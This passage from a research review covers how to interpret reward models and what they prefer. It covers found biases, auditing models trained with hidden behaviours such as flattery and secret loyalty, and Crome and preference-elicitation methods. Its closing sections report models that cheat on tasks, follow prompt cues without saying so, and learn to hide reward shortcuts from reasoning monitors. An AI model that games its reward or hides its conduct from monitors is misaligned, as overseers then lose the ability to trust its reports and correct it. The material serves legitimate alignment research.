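They studied a Skywork model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 held up on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. A typo in one answer led the search to spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40 points, then to repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76, and then to extra spacing, which raised it by 0.91. Triple spacing raised the score by 0.41, but the judge preferred triple spacing only 3% of the time.

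This result rules out the interpretation that the score tracks only answer quality, but it doesn't show why the spaces raise the score. The model might be responding to the number of tokens, or to a resemblance to some kind of formatted text. The effect appeared in many conversational topics but not all. The effect of ordinary formatting also depended on the topic, since lists strongly raised the score in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

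A search can also find the wrong description of a real bias. For questions about plausible but made-up events, one search suggested that the model favoured short quotations attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader description, that the model favoured specific and subtly false details. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points, while the judge preferred the altered answers only 15.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues warn that a description may be a special case of the true bias or merely correlate with it.

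Even "hallucinated details" may be too narrow. Any specific detail about a made-up event is false, so specificity and falsehood can't vary separately within this topic. A model that rewards specific detail, true or false, would give the same result. Adding true details to answers about real events, and then false details of the same kind, would distinguish the two interpretations.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for responses that the reward model scores wrongly, without naming any attributes. To find good responses with low scores, they start with a language model trained to write good responses. At each step, they choose one of its most likely next tokens that lowers the reward model's score, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To find bad responses with high scores, they start with a model trained on reversed preferences and choose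 tokens that raise the score instead. They count a result as a failure only if a clearly good response scores low or a clearly bad one scores high.

On two safety datasets, this method was better than random or attribute-guided edits at finding good responses that the reward model wrongly penalised. It was about as good as those alternatives at finding bad responses that the model wrongly rewarded. The difference suggests that some failures depend on details of a particular reward model that people wouldn't guess. The search returns only examples, so someone still has to work out what they have in common and test that hypothesis.

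In both studies, judge models decided which responses were good, so an apparent failure of the reward model can be the judge's mistake. Even a confirmed failure does not show which concept the reward model learned. If hundreds of failures all involved confident falsehoods, they would be unlikely to be random slips, but as with F, they could be errors in tracking accuracy or correct applications of the concept "accurate or confident". To predict what a policy will exploit, developers also need to know whether it is likely to write such responses. Wang and colleagues note that a policy may never try some of the behaviours they found.

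### Recovering a planted preference

Nobody knows the correct interpretation of an ordinary reward model in advance, so researchers can test an interpretation method by planting a preference and checking whether the method finds it. Wang and colleagues added a bonus to a reward model's score whenever a response had a chosen attribute: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, or a list. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects scores.

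The language model that proposes attributes often named the right one even when the noise was far larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues infer that it was not relying only on differences between high- and low-scoring answers, which makes the result less impressive. It may have mentioned lists because they are conspicuous. The model did worse when nearly all or almost none of the sampled answers had the attribute. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

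Other experiments plant beliefs about reward models in a language model. In one, researchers trained a model to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a version of a model that exploits such biases, so that others can test their methods on it. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that models give to possible next tokens to find out what fine-tuning taught them. The tokens it highlighted included "chocolate", which matches a claim that reward models favour chocolate in any recipe, and "Kotlin", a programming language.

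These tokens are good clues but incomplete interpretations. The planted claim about Kotlin was that reward models penalise one construct in the language, nullable types, but the word "Kotlin" alone would fit a preference for the language just as well. An auditor would still have to vary Kotlin code and see how the model responds.

In the largest test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the behaviour, which is a generous standard.

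| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied text-completion prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and varied prompts for a simulated user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. A method's success at revealing evidence is therefore not enough to predict whether an auditor using it will reach the right interpretation.

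Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The text-completion tool had a success rate of 83–87% on models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour. Its gains were much smaller on models that had learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models were trained not to confess using the stronger of two methods. A model trained on descriptions may repeat them when it completes a text, in which case the auditor can read the description instead of inferring a concept from behaviour. Conventional reward models learn from labelled examples and return only a number, so an auditor can't interview them or have them complete a text. The high success rates on document-trained language models are therefore probably a poor guide to how well an auditor would do with conventional reward models.

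## Richer training signals and what they add

A researcher who edits responses to test a reward model can also add the edited responses to its training data. Developers can also ask annotators the same question twice, let them abstain, relabel the pairs in which an unwanted feature is strongest, or write rubrics and decide cases in advance. Each method excludes some interpretations that ordinary comparisons allow, but relies on a new assumption about the people or models that supply the added information.

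### Training on edited responses

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which adds artificial pairs to ordinary preference data. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one attribute, with the aim of changing little else. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

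Crome also uses neutral pairs, which are meant to teach indifference to everything else. The researchers take two answers to one question, put them under an unrelated question, and label them a tie. The loss for a tie is

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

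In the example where every preferred response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, the original pairs fix only the sum of the two weights, say at 2. Suppose Gemini makes an answer wrong without changing its length, giving a difference vector of (1, 0). A model that scores only length, with weights (0, 2), gives both versions the same score, so it fits the new label poorly. A model with weights (1, 1) still orders them correctly. Suppose the researchers then put a long accurate answer and a short wrong one, both about kettles, under a question about the capital of Peru. Neither answers the question, but they still differ in length, so the tie label pushes the length weight towards zero, and only (2, 0) fits all three kinds of pair.

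But a reward model may still favour length only in responses that address the question, which would make the kettle answers tie as required. The rewritten pairs rule this out only if the rewriting doesn't change length, and Srivastava and colleagues mention that length can change along with clarity. They also tested this rule directly with a different neutral pair. They rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style, and labelled the two a tie under the original question. Language models match content imperfectly, so some of these ties are false.

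Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a developer doesn't need to list the irrelevant attributes. One term in the error of the learned weights grows as √(log(k + ℓ)/m), where k is the number of quality attributes, ℓ the number of irrelevant ones and m the number of edited pairs. Increasing the total number of attributes from 100 to 10,000 multiplies this term by only 1.41. The proof assumes that each edit flips exactly one quality attribute and never changes an irrelevant one. Real edits often violate the second assumption, because adding missing information usually makes an answer longer.

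### What Crome improved

The researchers compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for models built on Gemma 2 9B. The pairwise model predicts the preferred response directly, while the Bradley–Terry model scores each response separately.

| Questions | Pairwise, RRM | Pairwise, Crome | Bradley–Terry, RRM | Bradley–Terry, Crome |
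|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 82.5% | 87.8% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Chat | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Hard chat | 71.1% | 72.3% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 74.7% | 87.1% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 87.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 95.7% |

The gains were largest for safety, but the Bradley–Terry model got worse at both kinds of chat question. Crome also helped when reward models chose the best of 32 responses. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice for 45.5% of prompts and RRM's for 22.0%, with ties on the rest.

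reWordBench tests whether a reward model keeps its preferences when someone paraphrases the responses or adds irrelevant text or code. The pairwise Crome model beat RRM on 21 of 23 such changes. Yet its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM. Crome therefore improved accuracy in general much more than it reduced the damage from rewording. The version with ties under the original question did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. That is what one would expect if unrelated questions leave some sensitivity to style in relevant answers.

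Crome's main new assumption is that the language model names the right attributes. If Gemini listed a confident tone as a mark of quality, the edited pairs would teach the reward model to prefer confident answers. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment using a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, to name the attributes and write the edits. The pairwise model's average gain over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining gain as a sign that the method doesn't merely pass on the stronger model's knowledge. But about half of the gain disappeared, so that knowledge (or skill at editing) seems to matter a good deal.

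A filtering step could make the problem worse. The researchers keep only the artificial pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong, because it can learn the most from them. But a botched edit with the wrong label would also look like a reward model error. The researchers check the edits before filtering, but any mistakes they miss are more likely than good pairs to be kept.

### Finding preference dimensions from reasons

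Crome fixes what counts as quality before training the reward model. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) also start from a language model's suggestions, but use them only to list what people might care about. Each person's choices then determine the weight given to each item on the list.

Their example is a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student liked the small classes, not that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard Bradley–Terry model has no such background knowledge and treats every difference as an equally plausible reason. Language models do seem to have it when someone asks them to explain a choice in words. To use this knowledge, Wojtowicz and colleagues follow five steps:

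1. They sample pairs of options, from very similar to very different.
2. A language model, Qwen3-32B, writes the same number of reasons for choosing each option.
3. The language model condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For films, one dimension runs from "Emotionally Neutral" to "Highly Emotional".
4. The language model compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns its verdicts into a score for every option.
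5. A regression finds the direction in a text embedding that best predicts those scores.

Suppose the embedding φ has 4,096 numbers and V contains the ten directions that the regression found. The model for one person is then

u = Vᵀ (φ(A) − φ(B))

P(A chosen) = σ(θ · u)

where θ is a list of ten weights. Without this restriction, 20 choices would have to determine 4,096 weights, and at least 4,076 independent changes to the weights would leave all 20 predictions the same. With the restriction, 20 choices can in principle determine all ten weights. The price is the assumption that the reasons behind people's choices lie within those ten directions.

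### Letting people correct the inferences

Even ten weights can be ambiguous if two attributes always occur together in the choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore show people what the model would infer from each choice. The screen shows statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity" for the three dimensions on which the two options differed most. In one version, people affirm or remove each statement, and in the other they can move it to any of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love".

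The researchers average these answers into a list of weights, θ̄, and add two penalties to the usual loss:

(λ/2) ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first keeps the weights small. The second pulls them towards the person's answers, and μ sets how strongly.

Suppose someone always picks the film with one more unit of both emotional depth and action, and these choices fix the sum of the two weights at 2. The person affirms the statement about emotional depth and removes the one about action, which gives a θ̄ of, say, (1, 0). If we ignore the first penalty, the weights closest to θ̄ that add up to 2 are (1.5, 0.5). If the person can instead say they dislike action, θ̄ might be (1, −1), and the closest weights are then (2, 0). The choices fit (1.5, 0.5) and (2, 0) equally well, so the difference between them comes entirely from the corrections.

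When people affirm every statement, they add very little information, because θ̄ is then only an average of what the model had already inferred from the choices. Nearly all the new information comes from statements that people remove or change.

### Two experiments with people

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two experiments, having recorded their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well a model could predict each choice from the rest.

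The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. For the group that made choices without giving feedback, they compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions. For the two groups that gave feedback, they compared a model that used only the named dimensions with one that also used the corrections, to measure what the corrections added.

| Experiment and condition | People | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the new summary | Higher rating of the new prediction |
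|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | 153 | +8.1 | – | +1.46 |
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | 151 | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, choices only | 152 | +6.8 | – | +2.17 |
| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, choose a level | 146 | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

For the summary column, people used a six-point scale to compare two descriptions of their own preferences. For the last column, they rated one prediction from each model, on choices where the two models usually disagreed. Every result in the table except the −0.7 was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple tests. The standardised effects of the corrections on accuracy were small to moderate: 0.39 and 0.17 for dilemmas, and −0.08 and 0.24 for films.

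Random directions are a weak baseline because ten of them capture, on average, only about 0.24% of the variation between options in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The researchers also tried the first ten principal components, which come from a purely statistical method. For films, these predicted choices about as well as the named dimensions, so the language model's reasons produced dimensions that people can read but did not clearly improve prediction. The named dimensions did predict better for dilemmas, which is better evidence that the reasons identify what matters to people.

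The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. As choices accumulated, the models with and without corrections converged. This is reassuring because it suggests that the corrections were mostly consistent with the choices. But if emotional depth and action had always occurred together, more choices would not have helped test whether the corrections were right.

### Dimensions for chatbot responses

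Neither experiment used chatbot responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues found 15 dimensions for such responses but didn't test them on people. These dimensions capture 6% of the variance in the embedding differences between responses, compared with 15–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. The best 15 directions would capture about 43%. The dimensions also overlap more than in the other domains. For example, they include both conciseness and efficiency, and a learner would struggle to tell which one a person values.

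The 6% is not a share of people's choices. Two responses can differ in thousands of wording details that nobody cares about, and a good list of preferences would leave those out. It is more worrying that the list includes conciseness, structure, depth, creativity and formality but omits accuracy and relevance.

A learner restricted to this list could therefore resolve an ambiguity incorrectly. If accurate responses are always longer, a learner with a dimension for length and none for accuracy would have to reward length, unless another dimension happened to carry information about accuracy. The list also has a dimension for sustainability but none for irrelevance. In the Community Alignment data, responses that stressed sustainability tended to stray from the question, so the method would probably penalize the topic instead of the irrelevance. The interpretation would then be wrong, even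 though the finished model would be easy to read and its few weights might be well determined.

People could remove "you dislike sustainability" but couldn't replace it with "you dislike answers that change the subject", because they could only edit statements about dimensions on the list.

### Can stated reasons show what drove a choice?

In the first stage of this method, the language model writes reasons for both options without knowing which one a person will choose, so it can't be rationalising their choice. These reasons are hypotheses and don't have to be true of anyone. The method then uses people's choices to estimate how much each reason matters. Leaving out a reason can cause lasting errors, whereas a mistaken reason will usually just get a weight near zero.

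People's corrections are different because they are testimony about the person's own motives. Wu's experiment gives good reason to be cautious about this testimony, since most people failed to notice that they were justifying the response they had rejected. The film results also call for caution. People who affirmed or removed statements clearly preferred the summaries that used their answers, but those answers did not improve the predictions. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that preferences about films may be easier to put into words. If so, describing a preference fluently doesn't make the description a better guide to behaviour.

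The comparison is imperfect because the summaries people judged and the accuracy figures in the table didn't come from exactly the same model. The software produced the summaries during the session, with a μ that turned out to be too high. The researchers calculated the accuracy figures afterwards, with settings chosen by cross-validation.

For dilemmas, the corrections did predict other choices, so they carried some information about how people choose. People may know something about why they choose as they do. Or someone who has just affirmed "You prioritize moral integrity" may try to live up to it in the next dilemma, in which case the statement would predict later choices because it influenced them. Researchers could separate these explanations by collecting all the choices before asking for corrections, or by testing the predictions weeks later.

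A developer can treat any stated reason as a prediction about the annotator's other choices. If an annotator says they chose a response for its accuracy, they should also choose a short accurate response over a long wrong one. Checking this requires comparisons that were missing from the data, but a developer may need only a few, because the stated reason shows which ones to collect.

The reasons language models write, including the critiques some judge models write before their verdicts, need the same check. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe models that learned to follow cues in a prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. The models then argued for A without mentioning the cue. Siegel and Turpin's remedy was to train models to admit when a cue had influenced them.

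Newer models can also control what they write in their reasoning much better than earlier ones. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports OpenAI's tests of reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. This ability weakens the argument that a model's reasoning must be honest because the model couldn't have written it differently, though it doesn't show that Astra's ordinary explanations are false.

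### A penalty on written reasoning

Using stated reasons as a training signal can also make them less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was supposed to discourage earning reward without doing the task as intended, but a model can also lower it by not writing about the shortcuts it takes.

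Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have failed to mention about 11 of the original 100 and 46 of the 126, so the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Its reasoning would still have mentioned most shortcuts. The much larger fall in telltale words suggests that the model also wrote about its shortcuts more briefly or vaguely.

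In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, though the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model.

The result shows which habit the penalty reinforced in the model being trained. It doesn't identify a reward model's internal concepts, and finding it didn't require looking inside one. But the ambiguity is of the same kind as that between "is good" and "looks good to the annotator". If a model always writes about the shortcuts it takes, "takes shortcuts" and "writes about shortcuts" describe the same responses. They no longer do once the model learns to do one without the other, and a penalty that depends on the reasoning encourages it to learn this.

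Google avoids training directly against its monitors of written reasoning, according to a passage from its report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that adding such a monitor to the reward could make agents more capable and better aligned when optimisation was light, so the danger of training against a monitor depends partly on how hard a developer optimises against it.

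Penalising only the final answer may still affect the reasoning. In the toy environments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models for mentioning in their answers that they had cheated. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, although nothing penalised the reasoning itself. The KL penalty might have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs, one with a KL penalty and one without, in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. Only the model trained with the penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did. With one run of each kind, chance could explain the difference.
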